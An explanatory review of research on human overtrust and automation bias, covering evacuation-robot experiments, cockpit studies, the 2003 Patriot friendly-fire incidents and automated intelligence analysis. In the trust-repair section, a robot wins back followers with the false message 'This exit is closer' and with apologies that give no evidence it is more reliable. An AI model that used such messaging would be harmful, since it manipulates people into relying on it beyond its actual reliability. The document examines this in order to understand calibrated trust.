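# Overtrust of evacuation robots and of machine-supplied information in intelligence analysis

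## What overtrust is, and who is at risk

Overtrust is trusting an automated system more than its reliability in the situation warrants. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, looked for it early on among users of autopilots and factory automation. Roboticists and defence researchers have since studied it too, and much of their work concerns people in one of two positions.

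One person at risk is an office worker whose building is filling with smoke. An exit sign hangs over the doorway she came in by, but a robot in the corridor is pointing the other way. Evacuation robots are mobile machines that lead or point people to an exit in an emergency. Engineers want them because people often stay where they are when a fire alarm sounds, and some pass a nearby emergency exit to reach the entrance they know. Georgia Tech's news release *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports this behavior and describes a staged fire in which volunteers followed a faulty robot away from the marked doorway. The robot in the corridor may be pointing the office worker to a better exit than the one she knows, or it may be broken.

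The other is an analyst in intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), the military work of collecting and interpreting sensor data and reports. Software has drawn a box around a vehicle in a drone image and labelled it a missile launcher. He can pass the identification on or hold it back while he looks for confirmation. Waiting may give a real launcher time to move or fire, but passing on a wrong label may lead someone to bomb a lorry.

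### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when a wrong outcome would cause harm or loss. Reliance is what the person does, such as following the robot or accepting the label, whatever they believe.

Researchers have not always distinguished trust from the behaviour it can lead to. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, a review widely cited in later studies of robots and AI, collected definitions of trust as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or the risky behaviour itself. They defined it as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In the model they borrowed from social psychology, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Whether trust is an attitude or a willingness matters less here than the fact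 that it comes before behaviour. Other factors, such as workload and self-confidence, also affect what people do. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on is more trouble than it is worth.

An online experiment by Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2015), in *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, measured how often people followed a robot without reporting that they trusted it. Participants had to find their way out of a simulated building twice, and before each round they could choose to have a robot guide them. Afterwards they reported whether they had trusted it. In the second round, 26% followed the robot without reporting trust in a version that offered a cash bonus for speed, compared with 12% in a version that asked people to behave as they would in a real emergency. Both figures include people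 who denied trusting the robot and people who said trust had played no part in their decision. Many of these followers were curious, and a few thought that even this robot was better than searching alone. Conversely, two people whom the robot had guided quickly to the exit turned it down in the next round because they wanted to try the maze themselves, yet said afterwards that they had trusted it.

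Most people's answers did match their choices. The correlation between following and reported trust in the second round was 0.42 in the bonus version and 0.75 in the emergency version. Reliance is therefore decent evidence of trust but not proof, because a single act of following can have several explanations. Salem and Dautenhahn (2015) describe a study in which a visibly faulty robot got worse ratings than a working one, yet participants were just as willing to carry out its odd requests, including some that would have damaged property or breached someone's privacy within the scenario.

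Asking people whether they trusted the machine does not fully solve the problem, because the question is leading. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) raised this objection to the 2016 staged fire in *More Than Trust*. When they asked people in their own studies why they would comply with a robot, the reasons included its professional appearance, things people had seen in the media, and the setting.

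### How much trust is too much

Undertrust, the opposite of overtrust, is trusting a system less than its reliability warrants, and so losing help it could give. Lee and See, who call this "distrust", show both errors on a graph of a person's trust against the system's capability. Trust matches capability on the diagonal, exceeds it above the line and falls short below. Human factors research calls the corresponding behaviours misuse, which is inappropriate reliance on automation, and disuse, which is rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See's example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

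To use invented numbers, suppose that people escape a burning building 90 times in 100 by reading the exit signs and 60 times in 100 by following a robot. Someone who always follows the robot overtrusts it, and escapes 30 fewer times in 100 than they would by reading the signs. If an engineer then repairs the robot so that it succeeds 99 times in 100, someone who still ignores it and reads the signs undertrusts it, and escapes 9 fewer times in 100 than they would by following it.

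Whether a person trusts a robot too much or too little depends on both the robot's success rate and how well the person would do without it. A robot that succeeds 60 times in 100 is a bad guide where the signs work 90 times in 100, but a good one in thick smoke where people on their own get out 40 times in 100. An experiment that claims to find overtrust therefore has to establish how well people would have done without the machine. Robinette and colleagues gave participants in the emergency version of their experiment a rough baseline, telling them that about half of people had survived without a robot, that those with a good robot typically survived, and that those with a bad one typically did not. If "typically" means nearly always, a participant who wants to survive should take the robot whenever he thinks it is more likely than not to be a good one.

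The averages don't show how often the robot would be right when the signs are wrong. If the signs and the 60-in-100 robot fail independently, the robot would guide out 6 of the 10 people in 100 whom the signs would not. A person who could tell in each fire which of the two to believe would escape 96 times in 100, more often than under any fixed policy of following or ignoring the robot. This is the argument for calibrated trust, meaning trust that rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Wischnewski et al. (2023) describe the same idea as a match between how trustworthy a system seems and how trustworthy it is.

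A person's trust can be poorly calibrated even when it is right on average. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely trust tracks changes in a machine's capability. When resolution is low, a large drop in capability produces only a small drop in trust. They use "functional specificity" for how well a person distinguishes one function or mode of the system from another. An analyst whose software finds ships well in clear daylight images but badly through cloud needs a separate level of trust for each condition.

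By this definition, a person can overtrust a system without being foolish. The office worker in the smoke does not know the robot's success rate. If a fire service installed it and nobody has told her of a fault, a high estimate is reasonable, even though it may be far too high. She can also judge the odds correctly but underestimate the harm a wrong turn would do. Evidence that the robot is faulty gives her a reason to revise her estimate, which is why experimenters let people watch a robot make mistakes before staging the emergency.

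### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It is narrower than overtrust in that it describes how people treat conflicting evidence. But it also includes cases where people defer to a machine out of haste or habit, without trusting it much. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, repeat an older description in which people use automated output as a mental shortcut instead of vigilantly searching for information.

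The bias produces errors of commission and errors of omission. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that audit software for security flaws, restates this distinction from earlier research on people. An error of commission is acting on wrong automated advice, as when the office worker follows the robot into a dead end despite a visible exit sign, or the analyst reports a launcher when the image shows a lorry. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the analyst skips over a real launcher because no box appeared around it, or the office worker smells smoke but stays at her desk because the robot in the corridor has not moved. Omissions are harder to catch because the person sees no wrong advice to question.

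Definitions of automation bias vary. Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues (2020), in *In Automation We Trust*, include relying on automation too little as well as too much. They also use "analyst" for anyone who checks the labels an image classifier proposes, so their results about analysts are not necessarily about intelligence staff. The EU's AI Act uses the term only for over-reliance. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to stay aware of a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, as quoted in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025).

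The bias that researchers first found with older machines also occurs with AI. The second *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis of research by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), finds that people in some contexts over-rely on AI output and discount information that contradicts it, citing evidence from AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. Its main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and also when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI. Only the second result is about trust, since the extra effort would lead people to accept bad output even from a system they thought little of.

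Bengio and colleagues add that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. A rate measured in one setting is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another, so findings about office workers may not apply to analysts.

### The evacuee and the analyst compared

*Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), from the British defence ministry's science laboratory, Dstl, defines intelligence analysis as finding things out about the world in order to decide what to do next. The material comes from drones, satellites, radars, cameras, intercepted signals and open sources such as news and social media. Analysts once had too little of it, but they now have more than people could ever read. It arrives in many forms and at different speeds, and the quantity makes it hard to judge whether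 any one item is true. Analysts therefore use software to do things like search images for vehicles or sort incoming reports, so a piece of information may have been processed several times before an analyst sees it.

Some of the questions are what Dstl calls puzzles, which have an answer that someone can check, such as where an enemy force is about to attack. An analyst works on a puzzle by looking for objects and events, such as tanks or radio transmissions. Other questions are mysteries, such as what a country's foreign policy will be in ten years, and the analyst can only predict the answer. The question about the launcher in the drone image is a puzzle, as are nearly all the tasks that experimenters can score.

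| | Evacuee | ISR analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Usually none with the robot | Trained to weigh sources; may use the software every day |
| Time | Seconds or minutes | Minutes in a live operation, days or weeks for a longer assessment |
| Chance to check | Can look at signs, smoke and other people, but cannot test a route without taking it | Can compare other sensors and reports, or ask a colleague, if time allows |
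| Who bears the harm | The evacuee and anyone who follows | Mostly other people: troops, civilians near a target |

Analysts seem safer than evacuees in terms of training and the chance to check what a machine tells them. Dstl reports that analysts often compare a system's answer with answers from elsewhere, and learn about the system in the process. It also reports that they trust a system less when it does not show how it reached its answer, and that systems worth millions of pounds go unused because nobody trusts them. Undertrust is a problem in this work, and advice to be more suspicious of machines could make it worse.

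But checking takes time, and saving time is a large part of why armed forces buy the software. Dstl estimates that AI can cut a decision cycle from days or weeks to minutes, but that people then lose some of the time saved working out why the system gave its answer. An analyst under pressure is much like the annotators who left errors alone when correcting them took extra effort. Daily use gives the analyst a record by which to judge the software, which the office worker lacks, but after a long run of correct labels he may also stop checking.

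The last row of the table is harder to interpret. The office worker has every reason to care whether the robot is right, but fear and smoke make it hard for her to tell. The analyst works at a desk, and the people he puts at risk are elsewhere, though he may be careful if he must answer for his reports. He may also never learn that he was wrong. Dstl remarks that in military cases, often nobody knows what the right choice would have been. Without that knowledge, neither he nor a researcher can tell how reliable the software was, and therefore whether he trusted it too much.

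There is little direct evidence about people like him. Horowitz and Kahn observed in 2023 that experiments on automation bias rarely deal with military uses, even though armed forces are prominent users of autonomous systems.

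## Automation bias before the robot studies, up to 2012

Much of the early research on automation bias took place in simulated cockpits. By the 1990s airliners had computers that planned fuel-efficient routes, navigated and diagnosed faults. Kathleen Mosier at NASA's Ames Research Center, Linda Skitka at the University of Illinois and their colleagues wanted to know whether people still checked these computers' output.

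### A false engine fire

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, studied pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated routes on which the automation sometimes failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in this line of research, in which pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The experimenters reminded them beforehand that five other indicators would also reveal an engine fire. When the crew-alerting system announced a fire that did not exist, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine.

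These trained professionals made an error of commission, though a defensible one if they had no time to look further. An airliner can fly with one engine shut down, while an engine fire may destroy it, so it makes sense to act on a warning that is usually true. But the pilots did have other indicators to check. Aviation Today suggests that self-doubt may explain the result as well as misplaced trust does, because a pilot who has not been following events closely may assume he has missed something before he suspects the computer.

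Mosier and colleagues found that pilots tended to remember confirming signs that the simulator had never shown. The researchers called this "phantom memory" and found it again when they repeated the false fire with two-person crews. An operator may therefore sincerely tell an investigator about checks that never happened.

### Students with and without an aid

Pilots accepted the false fire warning, but this does not show whether automation makes people miss things they would otherwise have caught. Skitka tested this on 80 undergraduates, as described in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Each student completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to track a moving target, which took most of their attention, and watched four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, they had to press the correct button.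 Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid made recommendations that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. One student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

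The aid nevertheless improved overall performance. Students with it handled an average of 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, against 83.68 for those without. But someone who always obeyed the aid would have got 88 right. On average, the students who had it corrected between five and six of its 12 mistakes and mishandled about five of the 88 events on which it was correct. A student who checked the gauges at each announcement and kept watching them in between could in principle have got all 100 right.

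These students underestimated the aid's reliability. It was right 94% of the time, both in announcing events and in recommending responses, but their average estimates were 81% for announcements and 82% for recommendations. They still deferred to it, so the experiment shows excessive reliance without excessive trust, at least as far as estimates of reliability measure trust.

Answers to a questionnaire suggest why. Students followed more bad recommendations if they felt that the aid let them offload responsibility for the task (a correlation of 0.66) or believed that it made them more accurate (0.59). Those who thought the aid gave more bad recommendations followed fewer of them (−0.44). Skitka writes that this last result shows the most trusting students making the fewest errors, but her table correlates errors with the estimated share of failures, so more trusting students tended to make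 more errors. The students answered after the task, when those who had noticed the aid's mistakes would naturally have reported more failures.

### A second crew member, and a warning

In a second experiment, Skitka tested whether two people would catch more errors than one. She had 48 students work alone and 96 work in pairs, as pilot and co-pilot. She told some participants that they could verify the aid's recommendations and others that they had to. A third group learned about errors of omission and commission and how to prevent them. For half the participants, the word "Verify" also appeared beside each recommendation.

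Pairs made as many errors as individuals, and the "Verify" prompt made no difference. Nothing significantly reduced omissions, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Only the lesson about the two kinds of error reduced commissions, from 3.84 out of six under the ordinary instructions to 2.59. Participants who were told to verify but not told why made 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. The co-pilots had to solve 75 multiplication problems while watching the instruments, so the result applies to a busy colleague and may not apply to one whose only job is to check.

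A parallel study at NASA Ames found automation bias among professional pilots in two-person crews, but it included no pilots working alone, so it could not show whether the second pilot helped. These studies also do not show whether pilots resist the bias better than students, because a pilot who shut down an engine was responding to a rare and frightening alarm, while the students were pressing buttons for course credit. The comparison supports only the conclusion that professional training did not remove the bias.

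### Why people stop checking

Skitka considered two explanations for errors of commission. People may act before they look at the other information, or they may see it and give it less weight than the machine's output. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, proposed an account based on attention that allows for both. They reviewed studies of automation bias together with studies of complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system. Researchers had usually treated the two separately. Complacency occurred when people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for their attention.

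Someone in that position cannot watch everything. At first he compares the machine's output with the gauges, and they agree, so he moves his attention to work that seems to need it more. Later he may not look at the gauges at all, or may look without taking in what they show. If the machine makes a mistake with no visible consequence, he has no reason to start checking again. If he notices a failure, he becomes more watchful, at least for a time.

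Checking less is often sensible. Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong output, and *c* the effort, on the same scale as *L*, of a check that would always expose the error. A check is worth making when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. If an aid is wrong once in 1,000 outputs and each check takes 10 seconds, finding one error takes nearly three hours on average. That is too much work to avoid pressing a wrong button in an experiment, but well worth doing to avoid shooting down a friendly aircraft. People go wrong when they skip checks because *p* is low without considering *L*, or when *p* rises after they have stopped making the checks that would reveal the change.

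The attention account fits the events that Skitka's students missed, since the joystick kept them busy. It fits their opinions of the aid less well, because they followed most of its bad recommendations even though they thought it was wrong nearly one time in five. A heavy workload, or relief at handing over a chore, can evidently reduce checking even when trust is moderate.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and novices show automation bias, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Skitka's lesson about omission and commission errors cut commission errors by about a third and left omission errors unchanged, which supports the conclusion about training if "prevent" means "eliminate".

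### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air and missile defence system. Its task in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, and two people in a van supervised each battery's engagements. Batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory study of how the Army had handled human performance on the system, Hawley (2007) counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units. Nine were against ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

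The Tornado case has the fuller public account. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. On the night of 22 March 2003, the aircraft was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait as the second of a pair. It carried an identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, which answers coded radio queries from friendly forces. Ground crew had tested the transponder before engine start, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.

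As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew, who had been watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery queried the track and got no reply. Under the rules of engagement, the crew could now fire in self-defence, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They fired a missile, which killed both men aboard the Tornado.

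Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence says about one minute, while Hawley says less than 10 seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the computer's classification of the aircraft to its destruction, which includes the missile's flight. These figures may measure different parts of the event. The difference matters for judging the crew, who might have reached a neighbouring battery by radio in a minute but could have done little in 10 seconds except accept the symbol or hold fire.

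Less is public about the F/A-18, which Lieutenant Nathan White was flying when Patriot missiles hit it on 2 April. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* places the loss near Karbala, south of Baghdad. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the military investigation found that two batteries had mistaken the aircraft for an incoming Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The public summary omitted the reason for the misidentification and the specific procedures the soldiers broke. The operators may have deferred to a wrong classification, but the published findings do not establish this.

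### How much was deference?

In the Tornado case, US Central Command found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports this finding and attributes the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's transponder. The British inquiry identified a wider range of causes, and Caplin (2004), the defence minister who reported its findings to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame. The table lists the causes relevant to the crew's decision, as the Ministry of Defence describes them.

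| Cause | What went wrong | What the inquiry concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | The Tornado's transponder did not answer encrypted queries, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted mode | An encrypted reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch |
| Software | The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world | The criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq |
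| Communications | The battery's equipment was still in transit from the US, so it reached headquarters through a radio relay | A wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft |
| Doctrine and training | Crews learned to engage early and trust the system, and had little practice at spotting false alarms | Had the crew waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed |

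Deference appears only in the last row, where the crew accepted the computer's classification. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed the crew. They also had little information that contradicted the symbol, so this is a weaker example of automation bias than the false engine fire, where the pilots had five other indicators. Even the IFF query was a weaker check than it appeared, because Patriot's software already counted a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile. When the crew got no reply, they were seeing the same fault again.

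The crew overtrusted the system, which was less reliable than they had reason to think. Hawley reports that operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks. Developers had not fully corrected the problem, and information about it had not reached operator training. An Army inquiry criticised that training for teaching "rote drills" where crews needed judgement. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. According to a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of focusing on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

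Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley agreed that they were prone to automation bias but warned against blaming them too much, since they had largely done what the Army trained them to do. Much of the trust Vane complained of was therefore Army policy, and a crew member who doubted the symbol would have been going against his training.

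Missile symbols were also less believable than crews probably realised, because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, pointed out that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. Suppose that the system recognised all nine missiles but mistook one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile. It would have displayed about 10 false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Although the system would have been right about 99.975% of friendly flights, the odds that any given missile symbol was real would have been slightly worse than even. This error rate is invented, but two of the 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, and the only target that US batteries engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado.

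The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but suited this war poorly. It recommended more operator control and repairs to the IFF system, which had already performed badly in many exercises. Operator control helps only if operators can tell when the machine is wrong. When the Army tested new Patriot software and a larger command post in 2006, Hawley found that the test unit's training was again inadequate. Simulated friendly-fire incidents, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent.

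### The 2012 warning about intelligence analysis

By 2012 the US Air Force was considering more automation for its intelligence analysts. It had added 375 intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) aircraft since 2001 and could not hire enough people to interpret the data they collected. Some of its leaders favoured analytics, software that applies pre-programmed models to large amounts of data and produces finished conclusions. Folker and Bressette, two Air Force officers who taught at its Weapons School, warned in *Realizing the Potential of Analytics* (*Air & Space Power Journal*, 2012) that analytics could bring automation bias into ISR.

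Folker and Bressette accepted that analytics could reduce some human errors, such as the habit of favouring evidence that fits an existing theory. But they worried that the more complicated the software's task, the harder it is for an analyst to work out which factors produced the answer. An analyst who does not know this cannot judge whether the answer is right, and may end up "rubber-stamping" it. Folker and Bressette took this argument from a 2004 paper by M. L. Cummings on decision aids for time-critical work, and offered no new data on analysts.

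The cockpit experiments support the argument but also qualify it. Skitka's students could check the aid by glancing at a gauge, and they still followed most of its bad recommendations, so automation bias does not depend on complexity. But complexity does make checking harder, and it may leave even a diligent analyst with nothing to compare the answer against.

Folker and Bressette wanted the Air Force to train analysts in the methods built into the software, including hypothesis testing and calculating conditional probabilities. They thought most ISR staff lacked grounding in these methods and relied on intuition. Such training would go further than Skitka's lesson about bias, because it would give analysts a way to find errors as well as a reason to look for them. The calculation about false missile symbols is an example of the kind of conditional probability they had in mind.

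The article also warns, in a single sentence, that the effects of an enemy cyber attack on the software might go unnoticed. Tampering is harder to guard against than an ordinary fault because the enemy can choose when it happens. An intruder could leave the system working correctly for months and then alter its output on the day of an attack. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right about attention, analysts would be checking the output least by then.

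## Simulated evacuations, 2012 to 2015: would people follow a robot?

In 2012, while Folker and Bressette were warning that analysts might trust software too readily, roboticists at Georgia Tech worried that evacuees would ignore the robots sent to rescue them. Robinette and Howard, in *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots*, cited their earlier computer model, in which somewhere between 30% and 80% of evacuees had to trust the robots before survival improved significantly. Robinette and Wagner (2013), in *Building and Maintaining Trust Between Humans and Guidance Robots in an Emergency*, described their work on designing robots to "immediately generate trust".

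### A fire in a virtual mall

Robinette and Howard built a three-dimensional shopping mall that volunteers could explore in a web browser. Each volunteer started near the front entrance and walked to a highlighted area towards the back. Smoke then filled the view, and the volunteer received a message to evacuate because of a fire. The mall had no other people in it and three exits with signs, all about the same distance away. In most runs a robot moved ahead of the volunteer and pointed the way to one of the exits.

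One of the two robot designs was as tall as an adult, with red stripes and a fire department logo. The other was a white cylinder with "EXIT" on its sides and an arrow on top. Volunteers completed seven scenarios in random order, one without a robot and one for each combination of robot design and exit. The simulator recorded the positions of the volunteer and the robot every half second.

Fifteen male students aged 20 to 32 finished all seven scenarios, six of which included a robot. All fifteen followed the robot in at least two of those six, and five followed it every time. Robinette and Howard had expected few people, if any, to do so.

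The minimum of two is weak evidence of trust. Robinette and Howard do not say how they decided that someone had followed a robot. If they judged by the exit used, a volunteer who ignored the robots and always left by the same exit would still have scored two, because the robots pointed to each exit in two of the six scenarios. The five who always followed are better evidence, since they had to change exits to do so.

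Six volunteers said they had followed the robots until they understood the building, then taken whichever way seemed fastest. Four said they stopped trusting a robot when it passed a clearly marked exit to reach one further away. The robots' appearance made little difference to their ratings. Volunteers gave both designs between 5.1 and 5.6 out of 7 for trustworthiness and similar qualities, and gave firefighters 6.9.

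In a chapter of *Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence* (2017), edited by Lawless, Mittu and colleagues, the Georgia Tech team describes another online experiment, which tested robots against exit signs. Of 90 people who found a way out, 61% followed the robots. Many of them had not noticed the signs, and most of those who did followed the signs instead. A moving robot can therefore attract followers by distracting them from the signs, without their comparing the two and preferring the robot.

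### What one failure does

The team then recruited larger samples through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In one experiment, 120 people had to escape a virtual maze and could choose to have a robot guide them. Although they knew almost nothing about the robot, 77% chose to have it guide them.

*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) gives the full results of the experiment in which people escaped twice and could choose a robot each time. A good robot led them to the exit in about 30 seconds. One poor robot wandered for about 90 seconds before finding the exit, and the other stopped in a corner well short of it. In the bonus version, participants could lose up to a dollar for being slow. In the emergency version, their character died if they were not out within 60 seconds. The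 experimenters made each robot behave the same way in both rounds but did not tell participants this.

| | Bonus version | Emergency version |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the robot in round one | 90 of 106 (85%) | 90 of 129 (70%) |
| Chose it again after good guidance | 25 of 30 (83%) | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Chose it again after poor guidance | 42 of 60 (70%) | 31 of 60 (52%) |
| Reported trust after good guidance | 24 of 30 (80%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
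| Reported trust after poor guidance | 24 of 60 (40%) | 22 of 60 (37%) |

In both versions, people who had seen a robot fail were much less likely to say they trusted it. They were also significantly less likely to use it, but only in the emergency version. Robinette and colleagues concluded that small sums of money are a poor substitute for danger in research on trust. About half the participants in the bonus version said money was their main motive, and the rest cared more about finishing quickly or enjoying themselves.

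The 52% who went back to a failed robot in the emergency version may not all have overtrusted it. Participants had read that about half of people survived without a robot, so staying with a bad one meant giving up a fair chance of escape. But 13 of these 31 people said they were curious. Another eight thought the robot was still better than searching alone, six expected it to improve, two had not realised that it had done badly, and two trusted it because it moved quickly. Curiosity is a reason to follow a robot in a game, but it would probably matter little in a fire. The 52% also leaves out the 39 people who had refused the robot at the start and so never saw it fail.

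The choice of failures may have affected the results too. In pilot tests the team tried robots that went round in circles and never found the exit. One participant followed such a robot around a single obstacle for almost four minutes, then for more than nine minutes in the next round. Another followed one around the whole building for almost 12 minutes, although the bonus ran out after 90 seconds. When a robot kept hitting a wall near the exit, some people took the collisions as a signal that the exit was close.

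The team dropped these robots because participants did not recognise that the robots had failed. That made sense for an experiment on how people react to failure, but the main results therefore came from failures that most people could see. An evacuee whose robot fails less obviously may keep following it, as the pilot participants did. Robinette, Howard and Wagner acknowledge in their chapter for Lawless and colleagues that they had treated a possible early sign of overtrust as a flaw in their method.

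### From the meeting room to the fire alarm

The next simulation, in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015), was more like an ordinary visit to an office. Participants followed a robot to a meeting room. The robot either went straight there or first led them through another room and around it. Participants said whether it had done a good job, then received a message that a fire alarm had sounded and that they would die unless they got out quickly. They had 30 seconds. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, an exit sign pointed to another about as far away, and participants could also return to the main entrance.

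After good guidance, 71% of participants followed the robot in the emergency, compared with 24% after poor guidance. Of the people whose robot had taken a direct route, 55 of 56 said it had done a good job, compared with 21 of 58 whose robot had taken a detour.

Both figures are lower than in the emergency maze, where 97% and 52% chose the robot again. The maze had a single exit and no sign or remembered entrance to guide participants, so anyone who refused the robot had to search for the exit without help. People in the office had a better alternative, and most of those who had seen the robot get lost took it. The maze figures also came only from people who had wanted a robot in the first place, whereas everyone in the office had to follow it to the meeting room.

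### Apologies, promises and information

The team had found a reliable way to damage trust and next tried to restore it. After a detour, the robot displayed a message in a speech bubble, either when it reached the meeting room or during the emergency. The team showed some participants an empty bubble during the emergency to test whether the bubble alone attracted followers.

The analysis covered 319 people. The table's counts for the six groups that saw a speech bubble were reconstructed from the paper's sample sizes, total number of followers and significance tests.

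| Guidance to the meeting room | Message | When it appeared | Followed in the emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | None | – | 40 of 56 (71%) |
| Poor | None | – | 14 of 58 (24%) |
| Poor | Apology for the delay | On arrival | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Poor | Promise to guide better "next time" | On arrival | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Poor | Empty bubble | During the emergency | 15 of 38 (39%) |
| Poor | Apology for the delay | During the emergency | 21 of 34 (62%) |
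| Poor | Promise to guide better "this time" | During the emergency | 26 of 33 (79%) |
| Poor | "This exit is closer" | During the emergency | 30 of 41 (73%) |

After messages on arrival, 41% of people followed the robot again, compared with 71% after messages during the emergency, the same share that followed a robot that had never made a mistake. Robinette and colleagues concluded that a robot should wait to apologize until the next time it needs someone to trust it.

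Their conclusion that early messages did not work is less certain. Neither early message differed significantly from no message, but the groups were small, and in both the share of followers was well above 24%. Some of that increase may come from how the team selected participants. They excluded 29% of an initial 450 people for failing a question about what the robot had displayed. If the groups started equal in size, nearly all of those exclusions came from the groups with a speech bubble. People who had paid attention to the robot may also have been more willing to follow it. The empty bubble is therefore a better baseline than no bubble. The share of followers was hardly higher with early messages than with the empty bubble, but about 30 percentage points higher with late messages.

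The effect of timing is also partly due to wording. Robinette and colleagues favour the explanation that a promise to do better "this time" is a firmer commitment than one about a "next time" that may never come. The apology's wording hardly changed, and the difference in results between its early and late versions was not statistically significant on its own.

Memory may also matter. In a follow-up charted in Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, 23% of people trusted the robot after an early message and 70% after a late one. In versions labelled "small survey", the figures were 33% and 58%. If the label means the questionnaire before the alarm was shorter, people may have been forgetting the early message, or its effect may have been wearing off.

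The chapter for Lawless and colleagues reports tests of a larger set of messages, with 575 people in total. None of the messages given on arrival significantly increased the share of people who followed the robot, even when it combined an apology with a promise or claimed to have fixed its camera. During the emergency, simply saying that there was a fire brought that share back to about the level of the good robot, although participants already knew about the fire. Even saying that it hoped they had enjoyed their meeting produced a small increase.

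These messages led people to rely on the robot again without giving them good evidence that it had become more reliable. "This exit is closer" was false, since the marked exit was about as near, and Robinette and colleagues noted that participants did not try to check it. Believing the message harmed nobody because the robot was pointing to a real exit, but a robot that was still lost could display the same words. An apology can correct undertrust if a robot has recovered from a fault, but it can cause overtrust if the fault remains.

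Trust repair may also have limits that studies of a single mistake don't show. The World Economic Forum's *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (2023) describes research by Esterwood and Robert in which trust never fully recovered after three errors, despite a repair attempt after each one. *I Don't Believe You* (2019) adds that whether a repair succeeds can depend on how the robot's violation of trust is framed.

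### What the team expected from a real building

By January 2015, Robinette and colleagues had reported that trust in a robot fell significantly after a single failure. In their paper on trust repair, they went further and wrote that most people would not follow a robot in an emergency once it had made a mistake. This was true in the virtual office, but in the emergency maze about half of the participants used the robot again.

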